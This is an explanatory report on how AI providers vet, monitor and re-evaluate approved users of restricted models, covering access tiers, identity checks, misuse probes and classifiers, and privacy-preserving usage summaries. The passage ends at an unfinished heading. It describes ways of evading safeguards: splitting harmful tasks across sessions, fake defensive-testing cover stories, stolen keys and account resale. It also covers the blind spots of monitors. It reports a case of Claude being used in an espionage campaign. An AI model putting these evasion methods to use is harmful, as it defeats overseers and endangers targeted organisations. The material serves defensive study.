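# Reassessing AI model users after approval and withdrawing access already granted

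## Who may use a restricted AI model, and how is that decided?

Reassessing the user of an AI model means judging again, after approval, whether that user should keep a capability that the general public cannot have. This is necessary because providers (the companies that run models and decide who may use them, and how) no longer offer everyone the same access to the most capable models. A provider will often sell a heavily safeguarded version to anyone and open a less guarded one to users it has approved. The user is whoever holds the account, which may be one person or an organisation with hundreds of staff behind a single approval.

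Most of what providers restrict is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Axios reported in June 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, that the two American developers were converging on selective access for their strongest cybersecurity models. Anthropic's new public model, Fable 5, passed some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. The company had also extended access to a restricted model, Mythos Preview, to more than 200 companies and governments.

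An approved user receives an access grant, which is a permission with a scope, conditions and sometimes an end date. Providers may sort grants into access tiers that determine which models a user can access and which safeguards the provider relaxes.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Whether a request to an AI model is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a grey zone of such requests and gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does a person trying to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. A safety system that reads only the text has to give both people the same answer, so it either fails the researcher or helps the attacker. An attacker can also break an obviously dangerous request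 into mundane questions and combine the answers.

Letting users explain their requests does not help much, because an explanation is easy to invent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions: use a set of cloud credentials to search stored files for names containing words such as "password", download the matches, then clear the activity logs. Only the introductory text differed. All three models refused one version and carried out the other.

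Linder and colleagues conclude that a provider should grade the technical substance of a request and disregard the stated intent. Under their framework, the provider scores how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the work takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. An advantage is that users can't change the score by what they write about themselves. The drawback is that the vaccine researcher and the attacker still get the same answer, since their requests have the same substance.

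The two positions overlap, since both start from distrust of what the user types. Wybitul would rely instead on facts that are harder to fake, such as an identity document or an institutional affiliation. Linder and colleagues suggest, as an extension, that more thoroughly verified users could get more permissive treatment. They place know-your-customer checks at the strict end of verification. Banks have long had to carry out these checks of a customer's identity and background.

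### The use and the user

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), divides the decision into two parts. First, the provider writes a use-case policy, which sets out what kinds of work should get a dual-use capability, by weighing the ways people could do harm with it against its benefits. An applicant then submits a statement of intended use, called the declared use, and a reviewer compares it with the policy, much as universities require scientists to submit protocols for dual-use experiments. OpenAI, for example, requires applicants to its cybersecurity programme to provide identification and details of their professional use case on its *Request Daybreak Access* form.

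The second part is a user policy, under which the provider checks whether applicants are who they claim to be and whether it can trust them. Shah and colleagues borrow heavily from banking here. A provider could ask for government-issued identification and check applicants against lists of known terrorists. Banks also look harder at riskier customers, for instance by obtaining a full list of an organisation's real owners or searching the news for reports of crime. An AI provider also has the applicant's past queries, which may show a long record of safe use or a habit of probing the safeguards.

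An applicant may be acceptable even when the proposed use is not, and vice versa. For example, a respected laboratory may propose work that the use-case policy excludes, while an applicant whom nobody can identify may describe a good plan to defend a hospital's network. Suitability therefore depends on whether a given user should have a given capability for a given use under the current rules.

Shah and colleagues also say that, after approval, the provider should verify that "a user's queries over time align with their stated intention", drawing on signs such as a jump in activity or a change in who owns the account. The provider then has both a declared use, recorded when the user applied, and an estimated use, which is its current best judgement of what the user is doing with the model. The estimate can be wrong, and it can come to differ from the declared use for innocent reasons.

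Comparing a user's declaration with their later behaviour reveals more when the declaration is specific. "Security research" is consistent with nearly anything a user might do in the field, so a provider that accepts such a phrase has little to check later behaviour against. If the declaration names the systems, tasks and people involved, later behaviour can conflict with it. The DeepMind paper offers all this as a design drawn largely from other industries, and describes access control for AI as an emerging area with many options still unexplored.

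### Tying answers to verified users

Wybitul describes in more detail how verification could govern individual answers. The provider and outside experts first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and choose the proof a user needs for each category. In the paper's pathogen biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier checks whether it falls into a restricted category. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the required proof and, if not, refuses and names the missing verification. Where the classification is uncertain, the system might instead let the model answer, log the exchange more closely and send the answer for a safety review before the user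 sees it.

The case for verifying users is strong for requests that a provider already refuses. Verification would give legitimate users a way to get those requests answered, and the provider can require enough proof to deter most attackers. The case is harder to make for knowledge that models now give out freely, because every legitimate user who wants it would have to pass a new check. Wybitul estimates the burden from a dataset of one million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85 per cent of queries, while an existing safety filter wrongly refuses around 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of the burden would fall on biologists and their students. The dataset also covers only consumer accounts, so it is little help in estimating the effect on laboratories that reach the model through their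 own software.

Wybitul also concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that are also needed for harmless work, that certificates from one country may have no equivalent in another, and that linking users' real names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

Another limit, which matters more as time passes, is that the proofs on offer mostly establish who is asking, while Wybitul also wants context about why. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder has the training to handle dangerous organisms, but it is only indirect evidence of what the holder wants from the model, and it dates from the day of issue. The design therefore serves the user policy far better than the use-case policy, and it leaves room for the continuing check on queries that Shah and colleagues ask for.

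Classifiers can miss things, so Wybitul also sketched a model that keeps sensitive knowledge in separable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) later built a version, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add small modules to a neural network and train it so that what it learns from virology texts goes mainly into one module, what it learns from cybersecurity texts into another, and so on. The provider can then switch off modules for particular users. In a model with 800 million parameters, this matched the results of training separate models on filtered data, and for five sets of capabilities it took a fifth as much training.

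Switching a module off leaves some of the capability in place. In a simpler test on children's stories sorted by topic, the network without the module for one topic still performed on that topic like an ordinary model stopped 61 per cent of the way through training. Separately trained models that had never seen the topic reached 65 per cent, so the remaining ability comes from general knowledge that any such model picks up. The largest network in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the separation between kept and removed capabilities grew with size. If the method works in much larger models, moving a user to a different tier could change the capabilities available to that user, rather than only which requests the model refuses.

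### Models on a server and copies in the customer's hands

Every arrangement described so far assumes that the model stays on a computer the customer does not control. *Structured access* (2022) gave an early statement of this approach, in which developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system instead of distributing it, and prevent users from modifying it to get round the restrictions.

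The alternative is to release the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of arrangements, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download. Withdrawing access depends on whether the customer has obtained the weights. Until then, each request goes to a server, which can check a credential (the key, token or login that proves the request comes from an approved user) and refuse the request. After the download, the developer can no longer use the controls that Zhang (2026) lists for the earlier stage in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*: updating the safety filters, watching patterns of use, revoking access or shutting the system down.

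OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied a set of downloadable models, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of downloadable text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. A website that hosts the files can delete them, which hinders casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this does not affect copies people have already saved. The provider of a downloadable model therefore has to make its whole judgement about users before release.

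The model can run on another company's servers. Approved customers can use Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They still never receive the weights, but their access to the provider's model then goes through a second company.

Users can also have more or less direct access to a hosted model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access, where a user can try to steer the model towards harm, is the riskiest arrangement. A customer who receives only a finished product, such as a patch for a flaw, poses much less risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in selling such products, but its reasoning is sound, because someone who cannot give the model instructions has few ways to redirect it. A grant of access can therefore limit how a user reaches the model as well as what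 the user does with it.

### A security-testing firm changes its work

In a hypothetical case, a thirty-person firm that tests computer security applies for a tier with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards. It declares that it will look for flaws in its own website, products and internal network. The provider confirms the firm's registration and the identity of the director who signed the application, finds that the declared use fits its policy, and grants access. The firm keeps to that use for four months, but then its staff start running the model on clients' systems, which the application did not cover.

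The prompts barely change, since staff still ask the model to look for weak settings, confirm that an intruder could exploit a flaw, and draft the finding. But the model is now examining computers that belong to different people, and different people would suffer if something went wrong. The declared use has not changed since approval, but the provider's estimate of the use should change once it notices the new targets. The firm's identity is as well established as before, so there is no new objection under the user policy.

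It is now unclear whether the firm is a suitable user. Its clients may all have hired it and signed permission for the tests, which is normal in this trade, or one employee may be probing a company that has never hired the firm. The prompts can be nearly identical in both cases, and the provider cannot see the signed permissions that would distinguish them.

Who may use a restricted model also depends on the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and requires separate approval for such work on behalf of customers. OpenAI allows users to test systems they have explicit authorisation to test, but bars them from extending their access to outside customers. A firm that tested clients' systems with signed permission, but without Anthropic's separate approval, would therefore exceed its access at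 Anthropic but arguably not at OpenAI. A provider that learned of the client work might reasonably widen the firm's access or end it, and could not decide which from the prompts alone.

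## Why can an approved user stop being suitable?

The provider approved the security-testing firm based on the combination of who it was, what it planned to do, which model it would use and what the provider's rules allowed at the time. If any of these changes, the provider has not yet judged the new combination, even if everyone involved has behaved well. A provider can also find out that it misjudged the user or the use at the start, even though none of the four has changed.

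A stricter check before approval would help with some of these five changes and do almost nothing about others.

### The user changes

An approved firm can stop being suitable when another company buys it. The firm may keep its name, staff and account with the provider, but its staff now take instructions from an owner the provider has never checked. The provider could not have caught this at approval if nobody had planned the sale yet. Selling a business is ordinary and lawful, so the firm is at fault only if it had agreed to report a sale and did not. Its prompts are unlikely to reveal the change, so the provider would have to learn of it from a company register, the news, new billing details or the firm itself.

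Staff change too, usually without the provider knowing. In its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI approves an organisation, and the organisation's administrators choose which employees can use the relaxed safeguards. This is sensible, since an employer knows its staff far better than OpenAI does, but it means a firm could replace its entire security team and keep its approval. New logins and devices would suggest turnover, but they also appear when a firm is growing.

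A thief can use an approved user's access without the user knowing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of cases in which criminals stole companies' AI keys from those companies' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner was a victim and may not have been careless. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, but a stolen key to a restricted model would work in the same way, because a server that checks only the key accepts it from anyone who has it.

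If a user's key is stolen, the likely signs are abrupt changes in where requests come from, when they are sent and what tasks they are for. No check on the key's rightful owner could predict the theft, but a provider can set conditions when it grants access that make a stolen key less useful. For example, OpenAI accepts requests to its model GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

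Users who resell their access are plainly at fault. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting, describes "transfer station" services that pass requests through Claude accounts held overseas. Anthropic is trying to shut these services down, and it monitors accounts for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer. Checking users before approval does little to prevent reselling, because the person who opens the account may have a genuine passport and a clean record.

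### The use changes

A user can also stay the same but take up different work, as the testing firm did when it moved from testing its own network to testing its clients'. This can happen gradually. The firm might first help a sister company, then a supplier, then a paying client, without anyone there needing to decide to break a rule.

The firm could go further and build the model into a tool that clients operate themselves. People the provider never checked would then use the model under the firm's approval. OpenAI prohibits this by banning outside access, and it tells organisations that also serve customers through its models to turn on the relaxed safeguards only in projects reserved for internal work.

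How much the firm is at fault depends on what it agreed to. If the firm was granted access only for its own systems, it should have asked before taking on clients. But if the application required no more detail than "security research", the firm could reasonably have thought nothing had changed.

The provider might notice that the systems named in requests no longer match those in the firm's application, or that the firm's website now advertises testing services. Clients using the tool would also tend to generate more requests, and more varied ones, than thirty employees would. But the initial check could not have caught the change, because the declaration was true when the firm made it. Even if a reviewer had asked about future plans, the firm may have had none at the time.

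### The provider's estimate changes

Sometimes the user was unsuitable all along, and the provider learns this only after granting access. The applicant may have lied, or the reviewer may have made a mistake.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes users who lied about their purpose. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity, which it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, but they were using it to try to break into about thirty organisations, and they succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the ten days after detecting the activity, Anthropic mapped the operation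 and banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic changed its assessment of the operators because it saw what they were doing. There is no sign that they were honest testers who had turned to spying, since they had picked their targets before they brought Claude into the attack.

The case is limited evidence about vetting, because the operators gave their false purpose to the model and not to a reviewer. It shows that a capable attacker will use defensive testing as a cover story, but not that a reviewer would have approved an application based on it. A reviewer who asked for a company registration and a named director could have exposed an invented firm, but would have had much more trouble detecting a real firm that did honest work for some clients and spied for another.

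A provider can also change its mind about a user who has done nothing wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from people who had gone through Anthropic's identity checks. One said that the company approved them on 31 October 2026, then reviewed them again on 12 November and closed their account. Another said that Anthropic accepted their Chinese passport in a review but that they later lost access, while others kept using Claude after checks on Chinese passports. These are users' own reports about ordinary accounts, and Anthropic had published no totals. In the first case, it seems more likely that the second review had new information or weighed the old information differently than that the user's circumstances changed in twelve days.

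Monitoring can also make a suitable user look unsuitable. Shah and colleagues suggest that a provider could restrict a user who often triggers its safety monitors, but an honest malware analyst may trigger them every day.

When an approval was wrong from the start, the user is at fault if they lied. If a reviewer misread honest papers, either the provider is at fault or nobody is. The signs of a wrong approval are facts about the past, such as a forged document, a warning from another company, or activity that contradicted the user's declaration from the first day. A better check at entry could have found many of these facts because they already existed at the time.

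### The model changes

An approval for a weaker model may not justify access to a stronger one, even if the user and the work are exactly the same. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that an honest user of a model produces a benefit B, that a malicious user causes a harm H, and that the provider thinks there is a probability p that the applicant is malicious. Access is worth granting if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

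(1 − p) × B > p × H, which is the same as p < B / (B + H).

Suppose the benefit of approving a legitimate user (B) is 1 and the harm of approving a malicious one (H) is 99. The provider should then approve anyone whose probability of being malicious is below 1 per cent. If a new model doubles the benefit to 2 and raises the harm about tenfold, to 998, the limit falls to 0.2 per cent. A user who the provider thinks has a 0.5 per cent chance of being malicious was suitable for the old model but is unsuitable for the new one, even though the provider has learnt nothing new about them.

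A stronger model does not always call for a stricter check, because the limit would rise if the benefit grew faster than the harm. The result depends on what the model can do, which is why Shah and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and tie safeguards to thresholds on those tests. A provider can then restrict each access grant to named models, as OpenAI does by requiring a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

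The user is not at fault here. The provider needs no signal from the user to spot this case, because it knows when it is releasing a model and what its own tests found. No check at approval could have settled whether the user should have access to the new model, because the reviewer was judging the risk of an earlier one.

### The rules change

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers how people use its models and excludes no industry as such. The company also has rules about who its customers may be, which it tightened in September 2025. It already barred use in "unsupported regions", including China and Russia, but companies from those places were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

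Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar on users in unsupported regions to any organisation that owners in those regions control, wherever it operates. This includes entities more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that the companies would use its models to build military applications, or to improve competing models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

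The change could therefore bar a subsidiary in Singapore that was previously an acceptable customer, even if its parent, staff and work stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes, citing the *Financial Times*, that the rule could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Indirect ownership can be hard to work out. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm, the Chinese company's share of the software firm is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). But it can outvote the holding company's other owners and, through the holding company, the software firm's other owners. Anthropic's wording about control would therefore seem to cover the software firm, even though the Chinese company's stake is below half.

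The rule was still in force in November 2026, with no substantial revision. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version of the policy, effective 12 November, and said that most of the changes clarified existing rules. Some Russian media took this as a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the list of supported regions with the May version and found the two identical. By its account, the rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there along with their employees abroad, and companies in which people or organisations from those regions hold a controlling stake. The 2025 announcement also based the ownership rule on control, but it gave majority ownership by a company as its example, whereas Meduza's summary also mentions individual owners.

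A customer is not to blame when a new rule makes it ineligible, but it can be to blame if it keeps using the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow customers to use its services only in compliance with the regional policy, so a company that becomes ineligible cannot rely on having been eligible when it signed up. According to The Free Press Journal, Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts tied to its Singapore entity, while ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they reached through virtual private networks. An ownership check could expose the Singapore accounts but not the engineers' subscriptions, because the engineers appeared as individual customers.

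When a provider changes its rules, it may not know which existing customers the change affects. It can't screen new customers against a rule that doesn't exist yet, but it can collect facts that a later rule may need. For example, a provider that recorded the owners of every customer in 2024 could have applied the 2025 ownership rule much faster than one that recorded only names and addresses.

Other rules have changed since. *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 OpenAI would start screening outside services that give people direct access to its models. Governments can also restrict access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses a US directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

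### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists distinguish two problems that arise when one party to a deal knows more than the other. Hidden type means that a person has a trait before the deal that the other side cannot see. For example, a reckless driver may look careful when applying for car insurance. Hidden action means that a person does something after the deal that the other side cannot see, as when a careful driver buys insurance and then stops locking the car.

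The spies who posed as defensive testers are a case of hidden type, because they were malicious users who looked legitimate. If a legitimate user is approved and later starts attacking companies that never hired it, the problem is hidden action. Screening before approval can catch a hidden type because there is already something to find, but it cannot detect misuse that has not happened yet. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will therefore approve some users who later misuse the model.

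<br>

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 20 of them intend harm. The provider rejects 15 of the 20 and approves all 980 honest applicants. If 1 per cent of the honest users turn to misuse each year, about 29 will have done so after three years, alongside the 5 bad users approved at the start. A perfect check at entry would have reduced the total from 34 to 29. If only 0.1 per cent turned each year, about 3 would have done so after three years, and the 5 bad users approved at the start would be the larger group. Those 5 may be the more serious problem in either case, since a trained spy can do more damage than a firm that has become careless about permission.

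Figures on how many abusive users already meant harm when they signed up are hard to find. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and investigations, but that count does not separate those users from the rest.

The economists' distinction also leaves out some ways an approved user can become unsuitable. When the cause is a new model or a new rule, nothing is hidden from the provider, because it either makes the change or receives it. A company's type can change if it is sold after the check, but the simplest economic models treat type as fixed. So even when screening works well, its result applies only to the user as they were on the day of the check.

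Entry checks have some influence on later conduct. A firm that has given its real name and registration has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous account holder, and a provider can make approval conditional on a promise to report new owners or new kinds of work. Both measures depend on the user believing that the provider might discover misuse or an unreported change.

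## How can a provider tell that a user's purpose has changed?

A provider cannot observe a user's purpose, so it must infer it from what the user asks, what the model does in response and whatever else it knows about the user. The estimated use is the result of that inference.

At first, the provider knows little about the security-testing firm's purpose beyond what the firm declared, so its first estimate is that the firm tests its own website, products and network. Once the firm starts work, an automated tool can record each session's purpose and the system it concerned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm runs 400 sessions a month. For the first four months, all of them concern addresses registered to the firm, but in the fifth month, 90 concern addresses registered to other companies.

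The mismatch may mean that the firm has taken on clients, bought another business or started breaking into strangers' networks. The provider can ask the firm, and it also looks for facts that fit one explanation better than the others, such as a new page on the firm's website advertising testing services. It might then revise its estimate of the firm's purpose to "tests its own systems and those of clients, permission unconfirmed". It compares the firm's use in the sixth month with both that estimate and the original declaration.

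### What the provider can look at

Shah and colleagues list six inputs that could help a provider detect misuse, and these can also help it estimate what a user is using the model for. The narrowest is the user's prompt, which shows the task but often not the reason for it. The second is the model's initial answer, which the provider can check before the user sees it. This shows what the user would gain, which can be hard to judge from the prompt because a vague question can produce a dangerous answer and the model may refuse an alarming one. The third is the earlier part of the same conversation, where the user may have named the system they are testing or the client who owns it.

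The user's past conversations matter most for reassessment, because a provider needs to know how the user behaved before to detect a change. The provider can also compare the user with others by looking at their past conversations. If most approved testing firms send a burst of requests in the week after a serious software flaw becomes public, a burst from one of them is weak evidence that its purpose has changed. The provider can also use background information about the user, such as the company's registration, its owners and the declared use.

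A provider may not want to use all six inputs. Shah and colleagues point out that some inputs reduce users' privacy or require identity checks, that reading more material costs more, and that some tools can't read every input.

### Probes, classifiers, prompted models and people

The tool that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model has already computed these numbers, so a probe adds little computation or delay. Developers can also quickly retrain it or make it stricter.

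A trained classifier is a separate language model that gives each exchange a probability of harm. It can learn subtler distinctions than a probe on the same model, but it is slower, more expensive and harder to adjust. Alternatively, the provider can give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask for a judgement. A prompted model can take in all six inputs, including a long history, though each input adds computation and delay.

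Human reviewers can also read anything, but they are far slower than the software, and users lose more privacy as reviewers see more. Shah and colleagues suggest that people may nonetheless be harder to exploit than the software.

These tools tend to fail in different ways, so a provider can combine them. For instance, a small model can check every prompt and send the uncertain ones to a larger model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practice at the forum's member companies, says that developers typically layer several protections.

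Probes have usually been less accurate than monitors that read the text. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls them a promising alternative, because text monitors can add significant delay and computation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe that did better than a text monitor. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The probe updates a running memory as it reads, so its score for each word also reflects earlier messages.

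The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless transcripts. It then caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in new transcripts, compared with 72.7 per cent for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on one extra processor slowed the system's output by only 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users.

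If a 5 per cent false-positive rate applied to the testing firm's 400 monthly sessions, the provider would still get 20 false alarms a month from honest work. Ordinary customers might trigger fewer because the researchers chose hard cases, but security testing consists largely of such cases.

The probe also has trouble identifying a user's purpose. A language model labeled the probe's training data using a policy that treats dual-use work, such as testing a network for weaknesses, as harmful only if the aim is malicious. The probe can therefore detect a user's aim only when something in the conversation reveals it.

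### Purposes that show only across many requests

A harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT narrower questions than how to build a bomb, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

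Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a harmful task into steps helps an attacker. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, one of which was building a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures people to it). The attacks succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs when a single prompt contained the whole task, in 26 per cent when the steps came one by one in the same conversation, and in 37.4 per cent when each step went to a fresh session. Some models were no more vulnerable when the task was split, but on average the models refused less often when they saw less of the plan.

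A monitor that reads a whole conversation can catch some of what a single-request check misses. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. They measured performance partly by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks that the user had split into innocent-looking steps.

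The monitors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection as timely only if the first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the user's goal. In one transcript, that period ran from message 25, where the agent committed to sending a fraudulent email, to message 68, where it sent off the stolen data. By that measure, every monitor, including those that had scored well on AUC, did poorly on split-up tasks. Late detection is a serious weakness in a system meant to block harm, but it matters less for reassessment, because the provider can still learn something about the user from a flag at message 71, even though it comes too late for the victim.

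Other monitors follow an account across separate conversations. Brown and colleagues first showed that a single prompt reveals little. Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, scored an AUC of only 0.60 on prompts from split-up tasks, and 0.76 after they trained it on such prompts. They then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts, kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, and had a language model judge them together. This method raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the retrained Llama Guard's only from 0.76 to 0.79.

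An AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, so these figures don't correspond to any one false-positive rate. But Brown and colleagues found that false positives rose significantly for all their classifiers when an attacker hid harmful prompts among many harmless ones.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a record of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied. The system adds these components to the user's inventory and flags the user once the inventory contains a set share of the components for any one attack. In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75 per cent of attacks, compared with 44.6 per cent for a detector that judged each session separately.

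The paper reports precision, the share of flags that were correct, but gives no false-positive rates. The session-by-session detector had a precision of 96.2 per cent, and Magnet's other scores imply about 95 per cent. If half the scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged between 3 and 4 per cent of the harmless ones, and the session-by-session detector about 2 per cent. On that assumption, Magnet's extra detections came with few extra false alarms.

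That result may not carry over to approved users. Many of the harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are nothing like a professional tester's work. A firm hired to send imitation phishing emails to its clients' staff needs the same fake login page and persuasive message as a criminal. The firm's inventory would fill up within days, and the provider would have to rely on the declared use to interpret it. Magnet can also detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components.

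Isak and Dressman, like Brown and colleagues, assume that a harmful user uses only one account. This assumption is more realistic for restricted access than for public chatbots, because a user who has passed an identity check can't easily get a second approval. But thirty employees may share one approved account. If the provider can't tell them apart, it may mistake unrelated requests from several employees for parts of a single plan, or miss one employee's misuse among the honest work of the other 29. Separate logins for each employee would reduce both errors.

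All these studies tested whether monitors can separate harmful from harmless activity. A provider that reassesses users also has to notice when one legitimate purpose replaces another, such as when the testing firm starts testing for clients with their permission. The detection rates above are weak evidence of how well a provider could do that.

### Summaries that hide individual chats

Providers also want to know how people use their models without having staff read private conversations. Anthropic developed Clio ("Claude insights and observations") for this in 2024. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a process in which a language model first extracts the main features of each chat and removes identifying details. The system then groups similar chats and discards any group with too few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a final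 model grades the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for the first step. They tell the model to "assume neither good nor bad faith" and to leave out names and other proper nouns. They also tell it to be specific about potentially harmful conversations, because monitoring depends on that.

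These protections have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) therefore proposes a successor to Clio with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the published result can change when one record is added or removed. *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries.

A provider can use summaries like these to learn that users of a tier have, as a group, taken up work that the tier's rules were not written for. The summaries are much less useful for reassessing one user. If the testing firm's 90 sessions on other companies' systems formed their own group, Clio could discard it for having only one user, even though it contained more than 50 chats. If the sessions joined a larger group, the summary would not mention the firm. Differential privacy makes this limit stricter, since a result that barely changes when one conversation is removed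 can't reveal much about that conversation. To trace a summary to a particular customer, the provider would have to keep a link to the accounts, which would give up some of the privacy that the system was meant to protect.

### Signals from outside the conversation

A provider can find some evidence of a new purpose without reading prompts. Shah and colleagues take several signals of this kind from banking. One is a connection from a high-risk or sanctioned country, though the provider may have to prohibit virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, before it can trust this signal. Another is more activity than expected, which the provider can only judge if it asked the applicant what volume to expect. A third is a change of ownership.

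All of these signs have innocent explanations. Employees travel, and a firm that wins a large contract will send more requests. The signs are most useful for deciding which accounts to examine more closely, and several together are more informative than one. If the testing firm's volume tripled in the same week that it got a new owner and started connecting from a new country, the provider would have good reason to check who was using the account.

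A provider can also compare accounts with what others know about attackers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company checks potential misuse against trusted intelligence sources to identify hostile groups and compromised accounts. It also uses offline monitoring to back up its real-time safeguards.

Outside signals are weaker when the customer is software. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that identity checks designed for large customers renting computers for long training runs are harder to apply to many small, automated requests. If the firm's software sends prompts from a rented server day and night, the provider can learn little from the time and place of each request about who benefits from the answer. Ansari examined twenty ways to oversee models in use and found that most already have a basis in commercial technology, but that they are ready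 only for users of low to medium capability, and only if the company serving the model cooperates.

### When the provider keeps no text

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The model still has to process the text, so a probe or classifier can score a request and block it at that point. But a human reviewer can't later open the conversation behind an alert, and the provider can't run a better classifier over last month's traffic.

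The arrangement therefore removes most of the user's history, which reassessment needs most. Brown and colleagues' method would not work because it relies on keeping a user's most suspicious prompts, and Clio would have no stored chats to summarise. Each of the testing firm's 90 sessions would look like ordinary testing as it happened, and without a record of earlier sessions, the provider would not notice that the targets had changed. The provider would still have the firm's background details and, depending on the contract, possibly records of volume, timing and network addresses.

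A provider could get around this by keeping its conclusions and deleting the text. Magnet's inventory is a row of yes-or-no marks, so a provider could in principle fill it in while a session was still in memory and store only the marks. Isak and Dressman don't propose this use, and a customer might object that the marks are still a record of its work. Nobody could check a disputed mark later, because the conversation would have been deleted.

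The customer can also share the monitoring. OpenAI says it is working with customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work so that they "collectively have insight" into possible abuse, although it does not mention zero data retention there. The customer can see its own logs and knows which clients have given signed permission. Shared monitoring works well against a rogue employee or a stolen key, but badly if the organisation itself has changed its purpose. A provider can also avoid the problem by requiring users of its most capable models to accept some data storage.

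### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

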